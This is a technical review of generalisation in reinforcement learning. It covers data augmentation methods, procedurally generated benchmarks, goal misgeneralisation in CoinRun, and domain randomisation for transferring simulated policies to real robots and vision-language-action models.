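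These simulated tests took place on flat ground, so they show the drawbacks of smoothness in easy conditions but not its benefits when the physics changes. Panchal and colleagues tested one such change on the real robot by attaching a 1.2 kg weight to its hand. The policy with separate limits completed every run without help, while an operator had to step in to keep the robot stable under a baseline policy.

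## Benchmarks: data augmentation in place of randomised environments

Data augmentation varies what the agent sees without running the simulator again. Given a recorded transition with an image $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next image $s'$, augmentation replaces $s$ with an altered version $f(s)$, and sometimes alters $s'$ too, but leaves $a$ and $r$ unchanged. One transition can therefore supply many training examples. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) point out in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that domain randomisation needs a simulator, which is not always available.

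An alteration is safe if it changes neither the right action nor the return that follows:

$$\pi(a\mid f(s))=\pi(a\mid s),\qquad V(f(s))=V(s),$$

where $V$ is the expected return. Recolouring the background usually meets this condition. Mirroring the image may not, because an agent that should go left in the original should go right in the mirror image, while the recorded action stays the same. Changes in physics are generally out of reach.

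Agents that receive measurements instead of images are a partial exception. In *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020) multiplied the current and next measurements by the same random factors. In the linear system $x_{t+1}=ax_t+u_t$, multiplying both states by 1.2 gives data that fit $x_{t+1}=ax_t+1.2u_t$, as if the motor were 20% stronger, but the recorded reward still belongs to the original states. This scaling raised the average return of soft actor-critic (SAC) on all six simulated tasks they tried, but they tested it only in the training environment.

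### More levels or more regularisation

Most of the evidence on augmentation comes from video games, where a program can generate any number of levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* introduced the platform game CoinRun for this purpose. The agent starts at the left end of a level, obstacles kill it on contact, and the only reward is a coin at the right end. The researchers trained agents with PPO on different numbers of levels, always for 256 million steps, and tested them on new levels. These are the percentages of levels solved, averaged over five runs:

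| Training levels | Simple network, training levels | Simple network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved almost every level they had trained on but only two thirds of the new ones. Training on more levels steadily closed this gap. The deeper network trained on 500 levels did better on new levels than the simple one trained on 4,000.

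The researchers then kept the deeper network and the 500 levels and tried to close the gap with regularisation. L2 regularisation, dropout, batch normalisation (which rescales the activations in each layer using the statistics of the current batch) and data augmentation all helped. The augmentation was a form of cutout, which covers random parts of the image with coloured rectangles. Dropout helped less than L2 and needed twice as much training. Making the agent's actions more random helped most, either by replacing some of them with random ones or by increasing the bonus for keeping them random, but it slowed learning, so these runs lasted 512 million steps.

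Combining augmentation, batch normalisation and L2 regularisation worked only slightly better than using one of them, which suggests that they address much the same problem. The combination may also be unreliable. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019) added other regularisers to weight decay and augmentation on CoinRun, and of these, batch normalisation did worst. They suspect that regularisers that rely on randomness make the updates less stable, which is not worthwhile if augmentation already provides the same benefit. Augmentation also adds noise. *An Empirical Study on Hyperparameters and their Interdependence for RL Generalization* (2019) reports that the gradient stayed large late in training on CoinRun when the agent used augmentation, a sign that the policy had not converged.

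*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to the 16 games of Procgen. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to do as well on new levels as on the training levels. Beyond a certain number, adding levels often improved performance on the training levels too, so variety does not always make training harder. Networks with two or four times as many channels per layer learned faster and generalised better.

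Cobbe and colleagues also had a problem similar to the gradient variance that domain randomisation can cause. Rainbow, an extension of deep Q-learning, learned almost nothing at first. They suspected that the diversity of the levels made its gradients too noisy, so they averaged gradients over eight parallel workers, and performance improved greatly.

### Crops, colours and rectangles

Laskin and colleagues tested whether augmentation could replace some of those extra levels. Their method, RAD, alters the recorded images before each update and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. When an observation is a stack of successive frames, RAD alters every frame in the same way so that the agent can still see how fast things move.

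They trained PPO on three Procgen games for 20 million steps. These are some of their scores on new levels, averaged over three runs. Random convolution is Lee and colleagues' random layer, applied here to recorded images.

| Game | Training levels | No augmentation | Crop | Coloured cutout | Colour jitter | Random convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 100 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
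| BigFish | 200 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| StarPilot | 100 | 18.0 | 20.3 | 22.4 | 15.0 | 7.4 |
| StarPilot | 200 | 20.3 | 24.3 | 24.5 | 20.6 | 11.0 |
| Jumper | 100 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Jumper | 200 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.2 |

On BigFish and StarPilot, PPO trained on 100 levels with the best augmentation outperformed plain PPO trained on 200. Laskin and colleagues conclude that augmentation can be more effective than adding levels. This holds for their comparison, but 200 levels is still very few for Procgen, so the result shows only that augmentation can replace a small increase in variety.

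An unsuitable augmentation can greatly reduce performance. Random convolution cut the StarPilot score by more than half with 100 training levels. On Jumper with 200 training levels, none of the eight augmentations tested beat plain PPO, probably because new levels differ mainly in their layout. In a version of CoinRun where the new levels had unfamiliar visual themes, altering colours worked better than cropping.

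Mild augmentation can also greatly speed up learning. On a simulated walking task, SAC trained from images scored 42 after 500,000 steps without augmentation and 918 with random crops. The training and test environments were the same, so the gain came from faster learning rather than better handling of change.

### How augmentation can make the objective wrong

Using altered images in an unchanged algorithm causes a problem that Raileanu and colleagues identified in PPO. PPO collects a batch of data with its current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and then updates the policy several times on that batch. The main part of its objective is

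$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}\,\hat A(s,a)\right],$$

where $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage of the action over the policy's average. The ratio corrects for the fact that the old policy chose the actions. Before the first update, the two policies are identical and the ratio is exactly 1.

Naive augmentation puts $\pi_\theta(a\mid f(s))$ in the numerator. Suppose the policy goes left with probability 0.9 when it sees the original image, but with probability 0.5 when it sees a recoloured one. Then the ratio before any update is 0.56 for left and 5 for right. If left earns 1 and right earns 0, the advantages are 0.1 and −0.9. The correct objective is 0 at this point, but the altered one is

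$$0.9\times0.56\times0.1+0.1\times5\times(-0.9)\approx-0.4.$$

This is the value of a policy that chooses its actions from the recoloured image, which is neither the policy that collected the data nor the one the formula is meant to evaluate. PPO also stops reinforcing a change once it has pushed the ratio outside a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If the ratio starts outside that range, PPO may discard a useful sample before the policy has changed, while a rare action can get five or more times its proper weight.

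The altered objective still has some use, since the designer wants the policy to make better choices from recoloured images, and RAD often worked. But the distortion gets worse the more differently the policy treats the two images.

Raileanu and colleagues' remedy, DrAC, keeps altered images out of the PPO objective and uses them only in two penalties:

$$J_{\text{DrAC}}=J_{\text{PPO}}-\alpha_r\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid f(s))\big)+\big(V(s)-V(f(s))\big)^2\Big).$$

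One penalty trains the policy to choose the same actions for both images, and the other trains the critic to predict the same return. The outputs for the original image are fixed targets, so the penalties change only the outputs for the altered one. In the example, the policy penalty is about 0.37 and falls to zero as the probability of going left in the recoloured image approaches 0.9. The method is close to the output penalties that other researchers have used with visual randomisation, but it adds a second penalty for the critic.

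They tested DrAC on all 16 Procgen games, with 200 training levels, 25 million steps and ten runs per game. The table shows average scores as a percentage of PPO's:

| Training | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| Random layer | 88 | 78 |
| RAD, best alteration for each game | 109 | 131 |
| DrAC, best alteration for each game | 120 | 138 |
| DrAC, policy penalty only | 118 | 127 |
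| DrAC, critic penalty only | 108 | 115 |
| DrAC, cropping in every game | 113 | 133 |
| DrAC, alteration chosen during training | 119 | 140 |

Most of the improvement on new levels comes from augmentation itself. DrAC's further gain of 7 points over RAD is smaller than the standard deviation of either method, which is about 10. The penalties matter more when the augmentation is harmful. On three games, with greyscale or random convolution as the augmentation, RAD did much worse than PPO, while DrAC did about as well as PPO or better.

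The best alteration for each game is the one that did best on the test levels, which inflates the scores of both RAD and DrAC. The version in the last row of the table avoids this by choosing among eight alterations during training, favouring those that have recently led to high returns and those it has rarely tried. It did just as well, and cropping every image was only slightly worse.

Lee and colleagues' random layer worked well on new CoinRun backgrounds but did 22% worse than PPO across Procgen. New Procgen levels differ in layout as well as appearance, so learning to tolerate new colours solves only part of the problem.

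Choosing the training levels well seems to bring a separate benefit. A method that replays the levels with the most left to learn scored 128% of PPO on new levels, and Raileanu and colleagues report that combining it with their method brought the score to 176%. If the two gains were fully independent, they would multiply to about 179%.

### Augmenting one side of the update

In Q-learning, augmentation adds variance more directly, because the network's training target includes its own prediction for the next image:

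$$q=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\text{target}}(s',a').$$

$Q_{\text{target}}$ is a slowly changing copy of the network, which keeps the targets stable. In *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2021) point out that earlier methods undo this stability by altering $s'$ at random. Suppose the network predicts a return of 10 for the next image in one colour and 14 in another. With $\gamma=0.99$, the target for the same recorded transition differs by almost 4 depending on the colour drawn.

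Visual domain randomisation has much the same problem, because the simulator draws the next image in the episode's randomised colours. Designers who use augmentation can avoid this because they still have the original image. Hansen and colleagues also found that if the network trains only on altered images, these can dominate the gradient and make its predictions worse for all images, including the originals.

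Their method, SVEA, works like this:

1. Act on the original image and save the transition.
2. Draw a batch of saved transitions.
3. If there is a separate policy network, update it on the original images.
4. Compute the target $q$ from the original next image.
5. Alter the current image to get $f(s)$.
6. Update the Q-network to reduce
$$\tfrac12\big(Q(s,a)-q\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(Q(f(s),a)-q\big)^2.$$
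7. Move the target network slightly towards the current one, and repeat.

The policy trains only on unaltered images. It becomes robust because it shares its early layers with the Q-network, and only the Q-network's loss changes those layers.

Hansen and colleagues trained agents on five simulated control tasks, each in a single environment, and tested them with new colours or video backgrounds. All the methods used the same number of training frames, with five seeds. The scores below are averages over the five tasks, out of a maximum of 1,000. DrQ uses only small shifts of the image, SODA uses stronger alterations in a side task that trains the features, and overlay blends the image with a photograph.

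| Training | New colours | Video backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 603 | 578 |
| SODA, overlay | 826 | 810 |
| SVEA, random convolution | 895 | 687 |
| SVEA, overlay | 889 | 848 |

SVEA learned faster than DrQ did with the same alteration in 27 of 30 combinations of task and alteration. With random convolution, DrQ could match SVEA only by averaging over several altered copies of each image, which took about six times as long to run.

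A test with a simulated robot arm shows the cost of naive augmentation more clearly. These are success rates in per cent, in the training environment and in 25 environments with new colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions:

| Training | Reach: training / new | Moving target: training / new | Push: training / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 100 / 60 | 100 / 69 | 76 / 26 |
| DrQ with random convolution | 59 / 77 | 60 / 89 | 13 / 12 |
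| SVEA with random convolution | 100 / 89 | 100 / 96 | 72 / 48 |

On the first two tasks, naive augmentation seems to trade performance in ordinary conditions for performance in unusual ones, as critics say domain randomisation does. SVEA did at least as well in both conditions with the same augmentation, so the trade was unnecessary and the loss came from how the agent was trained. SVEA's results also suggest that much of the loss in sample efficiency is avoidable, although *DeGuV* (2025) describes it as an inevitable result of augmentation because the network must handle a greater variety of images.

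Hansen and colleagues also replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer that had about as many weights and was trained from scratch. The transformer overfitted more. On one walking task with new colours, DrQ scored 94 with the transformer and 569 with the convolutional network. SVEA raised the transformer's score to 877. On the pushing task, however, the transformer with SVEA succeeded in only 17% of trials in new environments, compared with 48% for the convolutional network.

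### Pretrained features and larger models

An agent may need less augmentation if its image encoder has already been trained on millions of other images. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Zhou and Pattinson, 2025) tests this with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment. The paper replaces DreamerV3's encoder with either DINOv2, pretrained on 142 million images, or CLIP, pretrained on 400 million. In one task, agents learned to pick up objects with a simulated arm and were tested on a table with a new texture. In the other, they learned to drive in clear weather and were tested in fog, rain and darkness.

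Agents with pretrained encoders learned no faster than agents with an encoder trained from scratch, but they did much better under the most severe changes. Fine-tuning only the last quarter of the encoder's layers gave the best average performance under those changes. An earlier study found that pretrained encoders generalised worse, but its tests were milder and changed properties that had also varied in training. Pretraining may therefore be most useful against changes that the designer did not think to include in training. However, the pretrained encoders were 4 to 17 times larger than the one trained from scratch, and the comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of pretraining.

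Research on smaller agents still uses augmentation. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) trains with overlay and random convolution and compares its results with SVEA's. *VIGOR* (2026) describes one method that uses frozen pretrained encoders to avoid relying on augmentation and another that uses a pretrained image generator to produce the augmented images.

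The most direct evidence on large models comes from Grooten and Vanschoren (2026), in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*. They took two vision-language-action models, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.5, that had already learned ten simulated tasks from demonstrations, and trained them further with PPO. They collected all the data with the original images and used altered ones only in the updates. These are some of the success rates under visual changes, in per cent:

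| Model and training | Textures | Lighting | Object layout | Camera position | Sensor noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, before PPO | 89.2 | 83.6 | 80.8 | 17.0 | 12.8 | 56.7 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, PPO | 95.0 | 95.9 | 92.2 | 45.7 | 40.7 | 73.9 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, PPO, overlay for critic | 95.8 | 96.9 | 93.0 | 55.1 | 67.8 | 81.7 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, PPO, overlay for policy and critic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
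| GR00T, before PPO | 41.2 | 31.5 | 24.2 | 14.6 | 23.4 | 27.0 |
| GR00T, PPO | 90.4 | 87.7 | 62.3 | 39.4 | 50.4 | 66.0 |
| GR00T, PPO, shifts for critic | 93.1 | 92.5 | 77.1 | 58.8 | 58.4 | 76.0 |

The $\pi_{0.5}$ model already handled most new textures and lighting, the changes that visual randomisation usually targets, but it handled changes in camera position and sensor noise less well. Ordinary PPO raised the averages by 17 and 39 points, and augmenting the critic's images added another 8 and 10.

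Training collapsed on both models whenever the policy received altered images. Grooten and Vanschoren think this happened because PPO clipped too many of its updates. That explanation fits the flaw Raileanu and colleagues described, because the data came from a policy that saw the original images. Grooten and Vanschoren advise augmenting the critic's images and never the policy's, but that may be too broad. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the same $\pi_{0.5}$ model with a penalty for acting differently on altered images, and it became more robust. Altered images may therefore be harmful only when they are used in PPO's probability ratio.

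The gains from augmenting the critic are harder to explain. The policy trained only on original images, and the pretrained visual layers were frozen, so nothing directly trained it to ignore noise. Grooten and Vanschoren credit better estimates of the advantage. Those could improve training in general, and the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ in ordinary conditions rose from 93.2% to 98.0%. All seven settings that augmented the critic of $\pi_{0.5}$ beat the run without augmentation, with averages from 75.9% to 81.7%. However, each setting had only one training run, and a baseline run that did poorly by chance would produce the same pattern.

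### The coin that never moved

CoinRun also shows that an agent can train on many varied levels without seeing the variation that matters. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels, far more than it needs to play new ones well, but the coin was always at the right end. When they tested the agent with the coin in random places, it still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

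Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent stays capable in the new environment but pursues a different goal from the one that earned reward in training. This differs from brittleness, where a walking robot, for example, falls over when the floor changes. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and the agent got the coin in 59% of levels, compared with 56% for a baseline agent. It probably ran into most of those coins by chance.

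When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it, and more randomisation helped further. So few levels can have a large effect because running right and seeking the coin earn the same reward in the other 98%, where the coin is at the end. Learning to seek the coin therefore doesn't reduce the agent's reward on those levels. With randomised friction, by contrast, a policy that suits slippery floors may lose return on all the others.

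The same arithmetic makes the problem easy to miss. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in more than half of the randomised levels, its average training reward is less than 1% below that of an agent that always gets it.

The amount of variation needed depends on the task. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of each level, and the agent learned to find it anywhere. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over a much larger area before the agent stopped relying on location. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem. The target's colour and shape had always appeared together in training, so the agent would have earned the same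 reward by following either.

Recolouring the line in recorded images might have settled that question in favour of shape, but augmentation could not have taught the agent to seek the coin. If the designer pasted the coin into a different part of a recorded image, the agent would still receive the reward at the end of the level. Cutout could make matters worse, because whenever a rectangle covered the coin, the recording would show the agent earning a reward at the end wall with no coin visible.

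## Real robots: does randomised training transfer, and is it needed?

Most of the tests so far took place in simulators. Policies trained with randomisation have also worked on real robots, but a success doesn't show that the randomisation caused it. To find that out, researchers have to remove the randomisation and run the robot again. (Mehta and colleagues' tests on a real arm compared two ways of choosing environments, which is a different question.)

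### The first transfers

He and Xu trace the modern method to three results, two of them from 2017. Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector entirely on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. It located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them. Sadeghi and Levine flew a real drone with a policy trained in randomised computer-drawn scenes.

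In 2018, Xue Bin Peng and colleagues did the same for physics. They randomised mass, friction, damping and delay in simulation, and the resulting policy pushed objects with a real arm without further training. The policy was recurrent, the kind the theory favours. *Sim-to-Real* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes using a recurrent network as an implicit way of identifying the physics while the robot is running.

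### OpenAI's robot hand

The best-known demonstrations used a five-fingered robot hand with 24 joints. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent policy with PPO to turn a block to one target orientation after another without dropping it. In simulation, they varied the masses of the block and the hand from half to 1.5 times their defaults, and friction by 30% either way. They also added delays, slack in the motors and small random forces to represent effects the simulator left out. In ten trials on the real hand, the median number of targets reached in a row was 13 with all the randomisations and 0 with none.

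That is a large effect, but the ranges had taken a lot of manual tuning. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, replaced the tuning with automatic domain randomisation, which works like this:

1. Start with a single environment calibrated to the real robot, so that every parameter's range has zero width.
2. In some episodes, pick one parameter at random and fix it at the lower or upper end of its range. Draw the others from their ranges as usual.
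3. Record how many targets the policy reaches, and store the result under that end of that range.
4. After enough results, average them. If the average is above a high threshold, move that end of the range outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, move it inwards.
5. In all other episodes, draw every parameter from its current range. Train the policy on both kinds of episode, and repeat.

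The overall width of the ranges is

$$\mathcal H=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\big(\phi_i^{H}-\phi_i^{L}\big),$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ are the ends of range $i$. An increase of 0.1 makes the ranges about 10% wider on average. They can grow far beyond what is realistic: by the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s².

The table shows how many block targets each policy reached in a row, with a maximum of 50. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand, and the ± values are standard errors.

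| Training | Width $\mathcal H$ | Simulation, mean | Real hand, mean | Real hand, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand, 14 days | −0.348 (upper bound) | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 | 1 |
| Automatic, 0.6 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 ± 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Automatic, 4 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 ± 1.2 | 2 |
| Automatic, 14 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, longest and largest run | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 | 42 |

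The two 14-day policies used the same amount of compute and the same training settings. They did about equally well in simulation, but the one with automatic ranges reached five times as many targets on the real hand. However, the manually chosen ranges dated from 2018, and both the hand and the simulator had changed since. When Akkaya and colleagues reran the original 2018 policy on the new setup, its median fell from 13 targets to 2. The comparison therefore shows that automatic widening copes with a hardware change that made the old ranges work poorly, but not that it would beat freshly tuned ranges.

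The table also does not establish that wider ranges themselves improve transfer, because the policies with wider automatic ranges had trained for longer, and either difference could explain the improvement.

The Rubik's cube results have the same problem. After 14 days of training with equal compute, the policy with hand-chosen ranges averaged 1.8 successful moves on the real hand and the policy with automatic ranges averaged 3.8, a small difference for ten trials each. The best policy, after months of training, averaged 26.8. It completed the full sequence of 43 moves needed for a thoroughly scrambled cube in two of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. Sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. When the policy had to rely on cameras for these angles too, the average fell to 12.8 moves and it never completed the sequence.

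### The cost of wide ranges, and what memory did with them

The cube policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience. It trained for several months on 64 graphics processors, while 920 machines, each with 32 processor cores, ran the simulations.

To see how much the gradual widening helped, Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on fixed ranges, taken from four stages of the automatic run. Policies took longer to learn when the fixed ranges were wider. On a common test in simulation, the automatic run progressed much faster than any of these policies. This fits Tiboni and colleagues' box-pushing experiment, where uniform sampling over the full range failed.

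The policies also appeared to identify their environment, as the theory of randomisation with memory predicts. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube onto another side took about 5.6 seconds, and the time fell to about 4 seconds for later flips. When the researchers changed the physics partway through, flips slowed and then sped up again. Erasing the network's memory had a similar effect.

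They then trained a small network to predict physical properties from the policy's memory. It classified the cube as larger or smaller than average with over 80% accuracy, but its accuracy for the cube's mass was only 50–60%, where guessing would give 50%. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that mass matters less for this task, so the policy benefits less from storing information about it.

The clearest comparison from this project concerns visual randomisation. A separate network estimated the cube's position and orientation from three cameras. Without randomisation, its average error in orientation was 4.0° on simulated images and 128.8° on real ones. A completely random guess would be off by about 126°, so the network had learned nothing about orientation that carried over. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°. A small loss of accuracy in simulation therefore bought nearly all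 of the accuracy in reality. (Each figure comes from the best of three training runs.)

### When the simulator has the wrong motors

Randomising parameters may not help if the simulator's equations are wrong. Tan and colleagues found two such errors when they trained Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to trot and gallop.

The first error was in the motors. The simulator calculated each motor's force so that the joint would meet its target at the end of the time step, while a real motor's force depends on the error at that moment. Strong corrections were therefore stable in simulation but made the real joint oscillate. Real motors also produce less additional torque as the current rises, so the robot sometimes sank to the ground under a controller that worked in simulation. The second error was that the simulator delivered sensor readings instantly, while on the robot they reached the neural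 network 15 to 19 milliseconds late.

Tan and colleagues added a motor model and a delay to their simulator, then compared three kinds of training for trotting: the original simulator, the original simulator with random pushes, and the improved simulator with random pushes. For each, they trained 100 controllers and ran the best three on the robot, three times each. All of these controllers did well in simulation, but only those trained in the improved simulator did well on the robot. Leaving out either the motor model or the delay made transfer fail.

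He and Xu cite this work as showing that randomised dynamics alone were insufficient, but the only randomisation in that comparison was pushes to the body, lasting 0.06 seconds each. Tan and colleagues group pushes with randomised physics because the two had similar effects in their experiments. A push does not mimic a delay well, though, so the comparison does not show what would have happened if they had randomised the delay in the original simulator.

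Even with an accurate simulator, randomisation still helped to narrow the remaining gap between simulation and the real robot. The best results came from combining it with a policy that received only the body's tilt and rotation speeds as inputs. With this combination, all nine runs covered more than three metres without a fall. Adding the eight motor angles to the inputs improved performance in simulation but worsened it on the robot, probably because it gave the network more details of the simulator to overfit.

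In simulated tests with varied physics, the randomised controllers had a lower average return but a smaller spread. Each test changed one parameter and left the others at their defaults, which is milder than the mixture used in training, so the lower average doesn't necessarily mean that training failed to find the best policy for its own objective.

### Walking without randomised physics

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained a four-legged robot called Laikago to trot and to pace (moving both legs on one side together) without randomising the physics. They used a feed-forward network, and the policies worked on the real robot straight away.

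One reason is that the policies could already tolerate errors much larger than the simulator's. In simulation, they coped with delays of up to 17 milliseconds, while the real robot's delay was under 4. The pacing policies could carry an extra 20 kg in simulation, while the manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is typically within 5% of the true value. The real robot was less capable than the simulated one when pacing, but it still carried 8 kg.

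An earlier team had failed to transfer policies directly to the same model of robot for the same kinds of movement, even with randomised physics, and had to adapt them on the robot. Xie and colleagues suspected two design choices. The earlier policies did not receive the body's velocity as an input, and their joints were much stiffer. The stiffness is $k_p$ in the rule that sets the motor torque,

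$$\tau=k_p(q^*-q)-k_d\dot q,$$

where $q$ is the joint's angle, $q^*$ is the target angle and $\dot q$ is the joint's speed. If $k_p$ is high, the leg follows its planned path even when the foot touches the ground earlier or later than expected. If it is low, the leg gives way.

They reintroduced each choice separately, with and without randomised mass, inertia, stiffness and delay. The table gives the largest disturbance that the policies withstood in simulation, averaged over three training runs, and the outcome on the real robot:

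| Policy | Extra mass (kg) | Delay (ms) | Sideways push (N) | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, original design | 20 | 17 | 43 | Worked |
| Pace, no velocity input | 18 | 12 | 22 | Failed |
| Pace, no velocity input, randomised | 9 | 38 | 13 | Failed |
| Trot, original design | 9 | 17 | 50 | Worked |
| Trot, stiff joints | 18 | 17 | 18 | Failed |
| Trot, stiff joints, randomised | 8 | 41 | 12 | Failed |

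Randomisation more than doubled the delay that the policies could handle, which this robot did not need. It did not help with extra mass, although mass was one of the randomised properties. Nor did it rescue either design. (With the original design, it lowered the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s.)

Xie and colleagues conclude that randomised physics is neither necessary nor sufficient in some settings. One success without it is enough to show that it isn't always necessary. The evidence that it is insufficient applies only to the ranges they tested and to a network without memory. A recurrent policy might have estimated the missing velocity from earlier joint movements.

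Their training also contained more variation than "no randomisation" suggests. PPO adds noise to the policy's actions during training, here with a standard deviation of about 0.08 radians in each target angle. At the stiffness they used, this is equivalent to a random torque of about 3.3 newton-metres at every joint. They credit this noise with exposing the policy to sideways and turning movements they had not deliberately trained.

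The conflict with Tan and colleagues' results is smaller than it looks. Minitaur's delay of 15 to 19 milliseconds is close to the 17 at which Laikago's policies began to fail in simulation, so it makes sense that Tan's team had to deal with delay and Xie's did not. When Xie and colleagues randomised only the delay, up to 20 milliseconds, the policy could handle 32 milliseconds in simulation and on the robot. They recommend testing which errors make a policy fail and randomising only those, which is good advice when the designer can list the likely errors. The bicycle robot described earlier fell immediately when its policy was trained without randomisation or noise, so Laikago's success does not carry over to every machine.

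### Random torques instead of random physics

If noise in the actions already provides some robustness, deliberately adding more might replace the long list of randomised properties. Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*, tested this on four-legged robots by adding a random torque to each joint during training:

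$$\tau=k_p(q^*-q)-k_d\dot q+\tau_{\text{rand}}.$$

In one version, $\tau_{\text{rand}}$ changes at every control step, so a joint reaches its target sometimes faster and sometimes slower, much as it would if delay or friction changed. In another, it stays constant for the whole episode, like an unexpected load. On the larger robot, ANYmal C, with a stiffness of 80, a constant torque of 20 newton-metres shifts a joint's resting position by 0.25 radians, or about 14°. A third version uses changing torques in half of the parallel simulations and constant torques in the other half.

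They compared these with the standard approach for this robot, which combines extensive randomisation with a neural network that imitates the motors. They ran the test in a different simulator, on 50 random staircases, with changes in body mass, friction and outside forces. A run counted as a success if the robot moved forward at least 2.5 metres in eight seconds without falling.

Policies trained with changing torques alone did worst. When the body's mass varied, the constant and mixed versions had success rates about 53% higher, and they were often close to the standard approach and sometimes better. The comparison probably favoured the standard approach, because the test simulator included a learned motor model that the random-torque policies had never trained with.

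A constant torque drawn once per episode is a parameter of the environment, so by the usual definition this method is still domain randomisation, with a short list of simple parameters. Since the constant version did about as well as the mixed one, most of the benefit seems to come from varying the torque between episodes. The experiment suggests that designers can skip much of the work of choosing what to randomise, but not that they can train without variation.

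Even two limits take some care to set. When Campanaro and colleagues applied random forces to the robot's body instead of its joints, forces above 5 newtons led to a gait of hopping on all four legs at once. The gait resisted pushes but wasted energy and was unsuitable for the real robot.

The hardware tests used only the mixed version. With it, ANYmal C walked over uneven ground outdoors, including with an arm on its back that the simulator had not modelled. It also worked on the smaller Unitree A1. This confirms that random torques can be enough for transfer. The tests don't show which approach transfers best, because they didn't include the standard approach or a policy trained with no added torques.

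### Appearance and geometry in vision-language-action models

In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran more than 10,000 trials on real robot arms to find out which kinds of randomisation help vision-language-action models.

They trained a model called OpenVLA-OFT to imitate 100 simulated demonstrations of each of five tasks, with no real data. In each version of the training data, they varied one property of the scene or all five. Appearance covered the background, the lighting and irrelevant objects on the table. Geometry covered the height of the table, by up to 3 cm either way, and the position of the camera, by up to 1 cm. These are the success rates on the real robot, in per cent:

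| Varied in training | Ring bell | Place cup | Use hammer | Stack bowls | Pick up two bottles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 26.2 | 1.5 | 7.2 |
| Irrelevant objects | 3.1 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 27.3 | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| Lighting | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.6 | 31.5 | 7.3 | 12.9 |
| Background | 11.5 | 10.2 | 2.7 | 40.4 | 12.3 | 15.4 |
| Camera position | 23.5 | 17.5 | 4.6 | 42.3 | 16.2 | 20.8 |
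| Table height | 36.9 | 24.8 | 6.5 | 49.6 | 15.4 | 26.6 |
| All five | 49.7 | 41.0 | 11.5 | 63.1 | 23.8 | 37.8 |

(The paper also reports combinations of three properties. For the bell task, the detailed counts for these contradict the headline rates and duplicate those of the bottle task, so they are hard to use.)

Varying the table height by a few centimetres helped more than any change in appearance. This is surprising because the real tests changed the background, lighting, clutter, objects and their positions, but did not deliberately change the table height or camera position.

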